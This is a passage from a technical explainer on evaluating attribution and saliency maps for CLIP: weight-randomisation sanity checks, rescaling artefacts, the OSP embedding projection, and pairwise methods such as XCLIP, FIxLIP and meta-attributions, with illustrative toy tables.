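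The label check gave similar results. Gradient maps changed a lot and GradCAM maps became more disconnected, while guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit. The finer detail that Guided GradCAM gives for CLIP may therefore be unreliable.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls passing the weight check a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. It isn't sufficient, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the model used. For example, pure noise easily passes if it changes along with the weights.

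Noise even gets the best marks, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. One common way to compare the maps is SSIM (structural similarity), which includes this factor for each small window:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in the window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance near zero, so the factor is also near zero, which counts as a large change in the check.

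The same factor equals 1 wherever both maps are flat, and GradCAM maps often have large dark areas. This may explain why, in the original results, GradCAM's maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the original maps, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed. Whether GradCAM passes therefore depends on how one compares the maps.

A failed randomisation test can also be misleading. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that most ImageNet pictures show one central object. An untrained network may respond to that object because nothing else is in the picture, so the maps from before and after randomising the weights can look alike and both be correct.

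To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained on this task and both photographs when its weights were random, so it passed the check. They conclude that the check, done carefully, may be too weak to separate methods. Guided backpropagation still has the weakness that its maps for "cat" and "dog" barely differ.

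Binder and colleagues add that a correct map should often persist when some layers are randomised. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to a patch of lake, random layers above them can't make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay dark in the map. Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the outputs for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals, and the explanation stayed largely the same. CLIP's transformers also add each layer's output to a running sum, so one would expect a similar result for them.

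The weight check can also contradict removal tests. In Binder and colleagues' occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, although guided backpropagation does badly on the check with random weights. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) sensibly treats a failed check as evidence against a method for a particular model and task, not as proof that the method ignores weights in general.

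### Weight randomisation on CLIP

A brief search found a weight-randomisation test for M2IB, which finds important features by adding noise, but none for Chefer propagation or GradCAM on CLIP. Wang and colleagues randomised a CLIP ViT-B/32 from the last layer to the first and showed that both the image and word maps changed. They call this a pass, but present it only in pictures, without a similarity measure. M2IB uses random noise, so a fair comparison would also include two maps made with the same weights.

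The map changed more once the randomising reached layer 9, where M2IB inserts its noise, and the layers below it. The map was therefore less sensitive to the top layers.

*Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) tested the effect of random weights on a transformer-based object detector rather than on CLIP. When the whole detector was random, the maps were meaningless. When a trained ResNet fed a random transformer, the maps were noisy but still had some highlights on relevant objects.

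Chefer propagation would probably pass a sanity check that randomises all of CLIP's weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that did not modify the gradients during the backward pass was sensitive to random weights. Chefer propagation doesn't modify them either, and clips only the products afterwards. It is less clear whether Chefer's first method, which uses LRP, would pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that plain LRP on a VGG network still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks were randomised. That result may not carry over to Chefer's version, which multiplies LRP by gradients.

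Randomising only CLIP's final projection would be a harder case. It would leave the last layer's attention weights unchanged, and a few patches get nearly all of that attention, so a one-layer Chefer map would probably stay bright in much the same places. That needn't be a fault, since the class token would still collect its content from those patches. LeGrad leaves out the attention weights, so it would probably change more and look better on this check, whether or not it is more faithful.

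The label check is much less practical for CLIP, because it requires training a new model on shuffled captions. Changing the text takes less compute, because it needs no new model. For example, if the picture shows a dog, one can compute the map for "a typewriter".

### Why a rescaled map always has a bright spot

Before drawing a map, software usually rescales it:

$$x'=\frac{x-\min}{\max-\min}$$

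The highest value becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0, however small the difference between them. The only exception is a flat map, such as a GradCAM map in which every value was negative and became zero.

Here are two invented maps of the same photograph.

| Patch | Raw value, "a dog" | Raw value, "a typewriter" | Rescaled, "a dog" | Rescaled, "a typewriter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.600 | 0.0060 | 1 | 1 |
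| Dog's body | 0.400 | 0.0041 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Lawn | 0.100 | 0.0009 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raw values differ about a hundredfold, but the two heat maps look the same, so a viewer would conclude that CLIP detected a typewriter in the dog's face.

Rescaling affects the weight check too. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled their maps to run from −1 to 1, and argued that this doesn't affect how people perceive them. But if a random network produced a map with the same shape at a hundredth of the strength, the rescaled maps would look the same and their rank correlation would be perfect. The method would then fail the check even though its raw values had changed.

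Unfortunately, keeping the raw values doesn't fully solve the problem for gradient maps. From the formula for the gradient of the cosine in the GradCAM section, its length at the image embedding works out as

$$\left\|\frac{\partial s}{\partial F_I}\right\|=\frac{\sqrt{1-s^2}}{\|F_I\|}$$

With the toy image embedding of length 5, the gradient's magnitude is 0.191 for a text that scores 0.30 and slightly larger, 0.198, for a worse match that scores 0.15. Later steps can change these sizes, but the raw map for an absent object is not guaranteed to be faint. Printing the similarity score next to the map is a better safeguard.

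### Taking the shared part out of the text

Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, attribute bright maps for absent objects to overlap between text embeddings. They compared the embeddings of all 1,000 ImageNet class names in pairs and found an average cosine of 0.59. The lowest was 0.10, so no two embeddings were orthogonal.

If $t_A$ is the embedding of an object in the picture and $t_B$ that of an absent one, one can split the second into a part along the first and a remainder:

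$$t_B=\cos\theta\;t_A+t_{B\perp A}$$

If a map is linear in the text embedding, the map for $B$ then contains a copy of the map for $A$, scaled by $\cos\theta$. Bilgiç and colleagues call this copy a ghost signal. Methods that clip negative values are only approximately linear, and Chefer propagation also multiplies matrices across layers.

Their fix, Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP), changes the text embedding before computing the map:

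1. Make a list of related concepts. The main version asks a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, for 40 per class: 15 lookalikes, 15 things that often appear in the same scene, and 10 broader or narrower terms.
2. Drop any concept whose embedding is too close to the target's.
3. Pick the concept with the largest overlap with the target embedding and subtract the shared part.
4. Pick the concept with the largest overlap with what remains, subtract the parts shared with all the concepts picked so far, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
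5. Rescale the remainder to length 1 and use it in place of the text embedding.

The toy embeddings from the first section show the effect. "A dog on grass" was (0.50, 0, 0.87) and "a cat on grass" was (0, 0.35, 0.94), with a cosine of about 0.81. Subtracting the cat caption's component along the dog caption and rescaling leaves (−0.69, 0.60, 0.40), whose cosine with the dog photograph is 0.06, down from 0.28. Doing the reverse to the dog caption lowers its cosine from 0.30 to 0.12. The dog caption now scores about twice as high as the cat caption, whereas the original scores were nearly equal.

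### How much OSP improves maps of CLIP

The main test uses photographs from ImageNet-Segmentation, in which the objects are outlined. For each photograph, Bilgiç and colleagues made one map for the correct class and another for a randomly chosen absent class, then compared both with the object's outline. A good method's maps should have high overlap with the outline for the correct class and low overlap for the absent one.

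They also report AUROC, the chance that a random pixel on the object in the correct map is brighter than a random pixel from either that map's background or anywhere in the absent-object map. A value of 50 percent is no better than guessing.

The table shows the results for CLIP, before and after OSP, in percent.

| Method | Overlap, correct name | Overlap, absent object | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
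| LeGrad | 58.66 to 61.33 | 40.88 to 40.74 | 79.62 to 80.64 |
| Chefer propagation | 48.71 to 51.32 | 44.88 to 42.99 | 77.63 to 80.14 |
| GradCAM | 44.68 to 51.43 | 33.83 to 34.23 | 65.39 to 71.82 |
| AttentionCAM | 40.14 to 47.96 | 33.34 to 36.63 | 52.68 to 67.73 |

Before any correction, a Chefer map for a random class that is not in the image overlaps the object almost as well as the map for the correct class. The gap is under 4 points, compared with 11 for GradCAM and 18 for LeGrad. Chefer maps beat GradCAM in most earlier tests, but in this test they depend less on the text than GradCAM maps do.

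Judging by its formula, AttentionCAM is the one-layer version of Chefer propagation, and popular demos use this version by default. Its AUROC on CLIP is barely above chance, while the version with all layers reaches 77.63. In Chefer's tests on ViT-Base, the extra layers added only a point or two, so using one layer seems to hurt CLIP much more.

OSP's gains are small for LeGrad and Chefer propagation and large for the two weaker methods, GradCAM and AttentionCAM. Most of the improvement comes from better maps for the correct name. OSP is meant to suppress maps of absent objects, but the overlap for those objects hardly changes with LeGrad and GradCAM, falls by only about 2 points with Chefer propagation, and rises by more than 3 points with AttentionCAM.

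The results also depend on the list of concepts. When the list is the ImageNet class names, LeGrad's AUROC falls by 2.13 points, and adding related words from WordNet, a database of word meanings, increases the drop to 2.34. On COCO, using its 80 class names raises AttentionCAM's score from 53.84 to 86.26, but LeGrad again gets slightly worse.

Bilgiç and colleagues chose the settings on just 20 images, looking for the widest gap between present and absent objects. It is also unclear why the baseline differs between runs. Before OSP, Chefer propagation's overlap for absent objects is 44.88 in the main results but 51.90 in the run with ImageNet names. The list of concepts doesn't affect that number, and a random choice of absent classes seems unlikely to shift it by 7 points over thousands of images.

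The evidence that overlap between text embeddings is the main cause of the problem is also fairly weak. If it were the main cause, absent objects with more similar names should have much brighter maps. The correlation is only 0.18 for Chefer propagation and 0.35 for GradCAM, so similarity accounts for about 3 and 12 percent of the variation in brightness. The bright spots for an empty caption suggest that something common to all texts may matter more.

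In a study, 200 participants looked at heat maps and guessed which object each map was for. With OSP, they guessed better, were more confident and trusted the maps more. OSP is therefore useful for making maps that are easy to tell apart, but people can guess the prompt correctly from a map that misrepresents CLIP.

### A faulty map, or a real response to the dog?

A bright map for an absent object may come from a bad method or from a model that really does respond to the wrong thing, as Wang and colleagues note about attribution in general. Bilgiç and colleagues treat it as an error in the explanation. But their algebra applies to CLIP's score as well as to the map. In the toy example, the cat caption's score splits into

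$$0.28\approx 0.81\times 0.30+0.58\times 0.06$$

About 0.24 of the 0.28 comes from the direction that the cat and dog captions share, so a map of that score should look much like the map for the dog caption. This shared signal is in CLIP itself, and removing it from the map hides part of what produced the score.

The map after OSP explains the similarity to a different text vector. It is similar to the contrastive maps in the first section and suits someone who wants to know what in the picture is evidence for a cat in particular. It can also hide real dependence on the background, because the list of concepts deliberately includes things that appear in the same scene.

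To find out which reading is right, one can cover the bright region and watch the score of the *absent* object. Suppose the maps for "a cat" and "a typewriter" both light up on the dog, and covering parts of the photograph gives these invented cosines:

| Text | Whole photograph | Dog covered | Equal area of lawn covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a cat" | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| "a typewriter" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

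The cat map is right, because the dog raises the score for "a cat". The typewriter map is wrong, or it shows a tiny effect that rescaling has magnified. If covering the dog had lowered both scores by 0.05, the maps would be right about the score, but the effect would not be specific to cats, because CLIP would be giving higher scores to many texts when the dog is visible. Repeating the test with several fillers, or painting in more lawn, would help rule out effects of the covering itself.

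Bilgiç and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests with the original text embeddings, and OSP changed the difference between the areas under the two curves by at most about 2 points. Those tests appear to track the score of the correct class, so they don't show what the maps for absent objects mean.

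## Which word matched which region: a test with four objects

For a photograph of a dog and a cat with the text "dog cat", Chefer propagation gives a map of the photograph and a weight for each word. Even if both animals are bright and both words have high weights, this doesn't show which word CLIP matched with which animal, because a first-order attribution gives no number for a patch and a word together. Two newer methods, integrated Jacobians and FIxLIP, compute those numbers. In a test with four objects, they score about three times as high as Chefer propagation and Grad-ECLIP, although much of that gap follows from how the test is scored.

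### Two models with the same first-order map

Two simple hypothetical models score this photograph and text. Each of the four inputs (two words and two animals) is either visible or hidden. The matching model adds 1 to its score if "dog" and the dog are both visible, and another 1 if "cat" and the cat are both visible. The swapped model adds 1 for "dog" with the cat and 1 for "cat" with the dog. With everything visible, both models score 2.

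The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides such a score among the inputs. An input's Shapley value is how much the score rises when that input is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one by one. In the matching model, the word "dog" raises the score by 1 if the dog is already visible and by 0 if it isn't. The dog comes before the word in half of the orders, so the word's Shapley value is 0.5. The same reasoning gives 0.5 to all four inputs in both models, so the two explanations are identical even though one of the models gets every match wrong.

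Other first-order methods also give the same results for both models. If we write each match as a product of two inputs that are 1 when visible, the gradient for every input is 1 in both models. Hiding any single input lowers each model's score from 2 to 1.

The models differ only when we change two inputs together. If we hide the word "dog" and the dog, the matching model still scores 1 for the cat, but the swapped model scores 0. An interaction attribution captures this by combining four scores:

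$$I(i,j)=\nu(\text{both})-\nu(i\text{ only})-\nu(j\text{ only})+\nu(\text{neither})$$

Here $\nu$ is the model's score, and the other inputs stay as they are.

| Pair | Matching model | Swapped model |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" and the dog | 1 | 0 |
| "dog" and the cat | 0 | 1 |
| "cat" and the dog | 0 | 1 |
| "cat" and the cat | 1 | 0 |

CLIP's score has the same kind of structure, because every term of the dot product involves both the image and the text. We can build the two toy models this way if we leave out the division by length. Let the dog add (1, 0) to the image embedding and the cat add (0, 1). In the matching model, the word "dog" adds (1, 0) to the text embedding and "cat" adds (0, 1). In the swapped model, "dog" adds (0, 1) and "cat" adds (1, 0). The image and text embeddings are both (1, 1) in either model, so even the final embeddings don't distinguish the two models.

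A first-order image map can still correctly show how much each patch matters for the caption as a whole, but it doesn't show what each word contributed.

### Integrated Jacobians

As with the toy embeddings, we could get a value for each patch-word pair in CLIP by taking the dot product of what the patch adds to the image embedding and what the word adds to the text embedding. But CLIP's encoders are not simple sums, so "what a patch adds" needs a definition.

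Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, define it with integrated gradients. A dual encoder needs a whole table of gradients, called a Jacobian, because each encoder outputs a vector instead of a single number. The method, which later comparisons call XCLIP or exCLIP, works like this:

1. Choose two uninformative references, a black image and a text made of padding tokens.
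2. Go from the black image to the real one in small equal steps, compute the image encoder's Jacobian at each step, and average the results.
3. Do the same for the text encoder, from the padding to the real caption.
4. Combine the two averages into one value for each pair of input features.

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^{a}_{ki}\,J^{b}_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the image and text features, $r_a$ and $r_b$ are their references, $J^a$ and $J^b$ are the averaged Jacobians, and $k$ runs over the entries of the embeddings. Every patch and every word has many features, so a final sum reduces the table to one number for each patch-word pair. The two averages can be computed separately only because CLIP's encoders don't exchange information, so this would not work in a model with attention between words and patches.

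Apart from the error of using a limited number of steps (50 in most of the experiments), the pair values have an exact total:

$$\sum_{ij}A_{ij}=s(a,b)-s(r_a,b)-s(a,r_b)+s(r_a,r_b)$$

This is the four-score difference from the toy example, applied to the whole image and the whole text. Moeller and colleagues assume the three scores involving a reference are close to zero, in which case the total would roughly equal the similarity score.

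That assumption is doubtful for CLIP. In the blog example from an earlier section, a picture had a cosine of 0.16 with "a rocket in space", so even a very poor match can score well above zero. If a photograph scored 0.30 with its caption, and the three reference scores were 0.15, 0.16 and 0.14, the pair values would add up to 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.16 + 0.14 = 0.13, so they would explain only 0.13 of the 0.30. For many purposes that's an improvement, because the subtraction removes part of the score that any image or text would get from CLIP.

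To save computation, the method also usually starts from the second-to-last hidden layer instead of the pixels and words, so a patch's value may partly reflect something elsewhere in the picture.

### What the pair values showed on CLIP

Moeller and colleagues tested the method with the pointing game. For each object named in a caption, the map consisted of the pair values between the object's name and every patch. On 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, the method scored 79.0 percent with OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Interaction-CAM, a pair version of GradCAM, scored 54.6 percent. Multiplying the final patch tokens by the final word tokens scored 21.4 percent, as expected, because those tokens aren't used to compute the CLIP score.

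An OpenCLIP model of the same size reached only 63.3 percent, but fine-tuning it on COCO's captions, without using any boxes, raised this to 83.2 percent. Results also varied widely by object. In the OpenCLIP model before fine-tuning, the share of positive value inside the box averaged 92 percent for sheep and 7 percent for snowboards.

The paper treats these differences as gaps in what CLIP has learned. But CLIP may instead recognise a snowboard largely by the snow and the rider, in which case a faithful map would put most of its value outside the box. The paper's error analysis is compatible with this. It sorted about 200 badly localised objects from each of three models, and roughly half came from scenes whose contents usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and sports grounds.

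In COCO pictures with two different objects, the value between a name and its own object was positive in 97.1 percent of cases. The value between a name and the other object was negative in 65.6 percent of cases, and in 70.1 percent after fine-tuning. GradCAM and Chefer propagation discard such negative values. Moeller and colleagues conclude from them that CLIP can penalise mismatches instead of just ignoring them. That seems plausible, but the values are relative to a black image. A negative value between "dog" and the cat means that the cat matches "dog" worse than black pixels do, so a different reference image could change some of the signs.

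The paper also tests captions in which one object is replaced with a different but reasonable one. This avoids the strange inputs of a deletion test, because the new caption is still normal English and the photograph stays intact. In 100 hand-made COCO examples, the similarity score fell in 95.2 percent of cases, and so did the pair value, which is the value between the replaced word and the original object's box. In a larger set with automatically generated captions, the score fell in 89.1 percent of cases but the pair value fell in only 74.1 percent. So in at least 15 percent of that set, the score fell but the pair value that should account for the drop did not. The paper says that its attributions should not be regarded as guaranteed to be robust or faithful.

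### FIxLIP: hiding patches and words together

Baniecki and colleagues, whose definition of faithfulness appeared in the first section, compute pair values without gradients. Their method, FIxLIP (faithful interaction explanations of language–image pre-training models), hides parts of the image and text and measures how the score changes. In game theory terms, the patches and words are players, any set of visible ones is a coalition, and CLIP's similarity score is the coalition's value. FIxLIP sets hidden patches to zero after normalisation, which corresponds to an average colour, and stops the text encoder from attending to hidden words.

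It uses the prediction formula from the first section, with the term for pairs added:

$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

$M$ is again the set of visible parts, and $e_{ij}$ is the value of a pair, which can be a word and a patch, two words or two patches. FIxLIP draws many random masks, records CLIP's score for each, and fits the values by least squares.

As before, each part stays visible with probability $p$, so a higher $p$ means lighter masking. The value for a pair is the four-score difference from the toy example, averaged over random maskings of all the other parts. Game theorists call this a weighted Banzhaf interaction, with $p$ as the weighting parameter. Shapley values have no such parameter and give the same total weight to every number of visible parts, so nearly empty inputs count as much as nearly complete ones.

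FIxLIP turns the pair values back into a first-order map with the formula $e_i+p\sum_j e_{ij}$, and this map makes the effect of $p$ easiest to see. In the matching model, the word "dog" has no value alone and a pair value of 1 with the dog region. At $p=0.5$, the word's first-order value is 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. At $p=0.7$, its first-order value is 0.7, because the dog region is visible 70 percent of the time.

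In tests on CLIP, $p=0.7$ gave more faithful results when less than half of the input was missing, and $p=0.3$ when more was missing. Values fitted with $p=0.7$ also predicted the scores of heavily masked inputs much better than values fitted with $p=0.3$ predicted those of lightly masked inputs. So $p=0.7$ looks like the safer choice, especially since scores for heavily masked inputs mean less.

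### Two million scores from a few thousand runs

FIxLIP needs a lot of scores. A ViT-B/16 with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, and each needs a value.

The dual encoder makes this feasible because FIxLIP can encode masked images and masked texts separately, then compare every image with every text. With 2,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts, 3,000 encoder runs give 2 million scores, since each comparison is only a dot product. The main experiments used about 2.1 million scores per image–text pair. On SigLIP-2, Baniecki and colleagues found that encoding separately cut model time more than twentyfold but total time only about fivefold, because choosing the masks and fitting the values also takes time.

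The scores are not independent, because one unusual masked image affects all 1,000 scores that involve it. The paper proves limits on how much this matters. In this example, the 2 million scores estimate the prediction error as well as 2 million independent scores would at best, and only as well as about 670 would at worst.

Even so, fitting all the pairs becomes impractical for larger models. FIxLIP then computes first-order values and fits pairs only among the 72 parts with the largest values, which leaves 2,556 pairs. It can instead keep only the pairs of a word and a patch. Filtering by first-order values could remove some of the interactions the method is designed to find. For example, a patch that helps one word and harms another could have a first-order value near zero, and the filter would drop it.

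### The test with four objects

To test whether a method links words to the right regions, Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet photographs into one image, for instance a cat, a goldfish, a plane and a pizza. The text names one to four of the objects. They used ten classes in ten combinations, with 50 images per combination, so every result is an average over 500 inputs.

For the word "cat", positive values on the cat photograph and negative values on the other three count as correct. The recognition score is the sum of the absolute values of the correct values, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all values. The table shows the results for CLIP ViT-B/32.

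| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer propagation | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley version | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The paper gives 0.25 as the score of a random method. With four names in the text, Chefer propagation and Grad-ECLIP score barely above that, while the pair methods score at least as high as they do with one name. On the finer grid of ViT-B/16, the results are similar, but the pair methods score slightly lower, with XCLIP at 0.87 and the best version of FIxLIP at 0.81.

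### How much of the gap is arithmetic

The fall from 0.61 to 0.28 would happen with any map that has no negative values, so it doesn't show that crowded pictures are a particular problem for Chefer propagation.

Say such a map puts 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of its value on the four photographs. There is only one map, so it has to serve for all four names. It has 40 percent of its value in the right place for the first name, 30 for the second, 20 for the third and 10 for the fourth, which averages 25 percent. Any other split also averages 25 percent. If the names count equally, the best possible scores for one, two, three and four names are therefore 1, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25. (The published 0.28 is slightly above the limit, probably because the words have different weights.)

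By that standard, the first-order maps do quite well. A score of 0.45 with two names means Grad-ECLIP put roughly 90 percent of its value on the two named photographs. It found the right objects but could not match each name to its photograph. The test confirms the toy proof on a real model but doesn't reveal a new failure of these methods, so Baniecki and colleagues reasonably call it a sanity check.

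The comparison with 0.25 also makes the pair methods look better than they are, since they can use negative values. A method that gave every pair a random sign would score 0.5 on average, and one that gave every pair the same negative value would score 0.75, because three of the four photographs are wrong for any name. The scores of 0.92 and 0.86 are still good, but they beat these baselines by much less than they beat 0.25. They also measure localisation rather than faithfulness.

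### One word at a time

An obvious alternative to computing pairs is to replace the single map for all four names with a separate map for each, one for "cat", one for "goldfish" and so on.

We can roughly estimate from the published results how well separate maps would work. The results for texts with one name are already an average over single-word maps, because each of the ten classes is the only name in one of the ten combinations. For ViT-B/32, separate maps would therefore score about 0.61 with Chefer propagation and 0.68 with Grad-ECLIP, however many objects we asked about. Both scores are far above 0.28 but clearly below those of the pair methods.

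Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) extend this idea in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. They compute a first-order map for every subset of the words, then use the Shapley value to calculate how much each word changes each patch's value. They call the results meta-attributions.

With two words, the calculation is short. The table shows invented values that a first-order method might give the patch with the dog.

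| Text | Value of the dog patch |
|---|---|
| no words | 0.05 |
| "dog" | 0.60 |
| "cat" | 0.10 |
| "dog cat" | 0.50 |

Adding "dog" to the empty text raises the value by 0.55, and adding it to "cat" raises it by 0.40, so the meta-attribution of "dog" is the average, 0.475. For "cat" the changes are +0.05 and −0.10, which average −0.025, although the maps themselves have no negative values. These two meta-attributions and the 0.05 for the empty text add up to the 0.50 in the ordinary map.

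The next table shows the recognition scores for four objects. For the three first-order methods, it lists the ordinary map's score first, then the meta-attributions' score.

| Model | Chefer propagation | Grad-ECLIP | MaskCLIP | FIxLIP | XCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.25 to 0.90 | 0.25 to 0.84 | 0.25 to 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| MetaCLIP-2 ViT-H/14 | 0.25 to 0.86 | 0.25 to 0.80 | not reported | 0.75 | 0.86 |
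| SigLIP-2 ViT-B/32 | 0.25 to 0.82 | 0.25 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| SigLIP-2 ViT-L/16 | 0.25 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.87 | 0.31 to 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

On CLIP, Chefer propagation moves from last to first in the table with no change to its formula. The method can separate the objects, but it scored low in the first version of the test because that version made one map for the whole caption.

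Much of this improvement doesn't even need the subsets. In the same experiment with a single name in the text, plain Chefer maps scored 0.77 on CLIP, so four separate maps would come close to FIxLIP's 0.79. (Chefer propagation scored only 0.60 on the same model in the earlier test, which used mostly different classes.)

Subtracting the map for the empty text can also make a large difference. With only one name, the meta-attribution is the map for that name minus the map for the empty text, and this subtraction raised MaskCLIP's score from 0.30 to 0.86. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that a large part of CLIP's patch maps is the same for every text. Some of the gain must come from the negative values that the subtraction creates, since the measure counts them as correct on three quarters of the image.

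XCLIP does about as well on SigLIP-2 as random signs would. XCLIP's original experiments didn't include this model, so it is unclear whether the method or its adaptation is at fault. SigLIP-2 has no class token, and Baniecki and colleagues had to rewrite the three first-order methods for it as well. They left out MaskCLIP on MetaCLIP-2 because the maps made no sense. They suspect that the value vectors in such a deep model have mixed too much to describe single patches.

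Separate maps and meta-attributions measure something slightly different from what a pair method measures. A map for "dog" explains the score of the text "dog", which has little to do with the word's role in a caption like "a hot dog next to a cat". Meta-attributions partly fix this because they use the full caption and many shorter versions of it. But they break down a map rather than CLIP's score, so if Chefer propagation marks a patch that CLIP didn't use, the meta-attributions will divide that error among the words.

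The 2026 paper also reports only the recognition score for meta-attributions on CLIP, with no faithfulness test. It compares three ways of hiding a word: deleting it, blocking attention to it and replacing it with a filler. The choice of method changed the recognition scores by at most 0.05.

### Do pair values predict the score better?

The evidence on faithfulness comes mainly from the FIxLIP paper. Baniecki and colleagues took 1,000 image–caption pairs from COCO and created 1,000 random masks for each. They compared CLIP's score for each masked input with each explanation's prediction, which is the sum of its values for the visible parts. The rank correlation was only about 0.5 for the existing methods and clearly higher for FIxLIP.

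FIxLIP should be expected to do better on this test, since it fits its values to scores of inputs masked in the same way. The comparison shows that CLIP's responses to masking can be predicted much better than Chefer or Grad-ECLIP maps predict them. It doesn't show that those maps rank the patches badly, because the test adds patch values to word values, and the two have no common scale in Chefer propagation. A map could rank both the patches and the words perfectly and still do badly on their sum.

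The same paper extends the deletion and insertion tests to pairs. For each number of visible parts, the test uses the set of patches and words with the highest score predicted from the explanation. With a first-order method, each set contains the previous one. With pairs, the best small set might be the word "child" and the child's face, while the best larger set might leave out the child and show a man with a pizza. FIxLIP did better than Chefer propagation, Grad-ECLIP and XCLIP, and it could also find parts whose removal raised the score, which the gradient methods missed.

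XCLIP did badly in this test, despite having the best recognition score with four objects. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to XCLIP assigning values only to pairs of a word and a patch, and not to single words, single patches, pairs of words or pairs of patches. It can therefore show which region goes with "dog", but it poorly predicts how the similarity score changes when parts of both the caption and the image are removed.

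XCLIP had done well in the removal tests by Moeller and colleagues. On OpenAI's model, deleting patches in XCLIP's order gave an area under the score curve of 16.33 and inserting them gave 24.43, compared with 20.47 for a random order in both tests. But those tests changed only one input at a time, and they compared XCLIP only with other pair methods. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, since XCLIP seems to work for a fixed caption and fail when words and patches are removed together.

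FIxLIP was tested on the 1,000 COCO pairs with the highest similarity scores, so its results may not hold for pairs that CLIP scores lower. Its faithfulness also dropped with the larger number of patches in ViT-B/16.

### What pairs cost

XCLIP's published code ran out of memory on ViT-B/16 for captions with more than 24 tokens, which are common in COCO. Meta-attributions take little compute for short texts, since four words have only 16 subsets. A 12-word caption has 4,096, and computing a map for each would take over a minute at Grad-ECLIP's 0.017 seconds per map, so longer texts require sampling the subsets.

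Pair values are also harder to read. For a ViT-B/16 and 30 text tokens, a first-order explanation has 226 numbers, while a FIxLIP explanation could have more than 25,000. In practice, people pick one word and look at a heat map of its pairs, or list the strongest few, which is how the FIxLIP paper found a link between the word "doll" and a patch that reads "dollar". Baniecki's group did not test in either paper whether people understand CLIP better with pair values than with ordinary maps. They call for such studies in the first paper and acknowledge in the second that interactions demand more of the reader.

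The argument against first-order maps also applies to pairs. Matching "hot dog" to a sausage involves two words and a region, and one can easily construct two models that agree on every pair and differ only in such triples. The metagame paper partly addresses this, because the same calculation can give the joint effect of two words on a patch. In one example, it separates "black dog" from "dog" in a photograph with more than one dog. But each added level multiplies the number of values someone has to inspect.

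## What people have learned about CLIP from these maps

Researchers have used attribution maps to support general claims about CLIP, for example that it neglects some of the words in a caption or that it recognises bananas by their colour. A map can suggest such a claim, but confirming it requires a measurement that doesn't depend on the map, such as the change in CLIP's score after someone edits the photograph or swaps a word. Some published claims have at least partly passed such a test, while others are based on one to three pictures.

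### Nouns and neglected words

In *No Token Left Behind*, Paiss, Chefer and Wolf (2022) ran Chefer propagation on CLIP's text encoder for every matching image–caption pair in the COCO validation set. They divided each caption's word weights by its largest weight, labelled the parts of speech with software, and averaged the weights for each part of speech. Nouns had the highest average, well above adjectives and prepositions. They concluded that CLIP's score depends mainly on whether the objects in the caption appear in the image, and less on their attributes or positions.

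Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with Grad-ECLIP. They took the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of COCO captions and compared each word's average weight with human ratings of how concrete the word is. Concreteness accounted for 32 percent of the variation in weight. How often a word appears in web text had no obvious relationship with its weight, so they argue that CLIP isn't simply favouring common words. (They had to count words in a substitute collection, because CLIP's own training text isn't public.)

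The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, although both rely on gradients from the same end token. But neither result shows how much the score would change if a caption used "under" instead of "on". Swapping the word and recording the score would measure that directly.

Some evidence of neglect doesn't rely on maps. FuseDream, an image generator guided by CLIP, starts by making many random images and keeping the ten that CLIP scores highest for the prompt. For "a photo of a strawberry muffin", Paiss and colleagues found that all ten featured strawberries, and the final pictures looked like strawberries instead of muffins. So CLIP gave high scores to images that matched only one of the two nouns. They found the same problem with other compound nouns, such as "apple juice".

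### Steering CLIP with its own relevance scores

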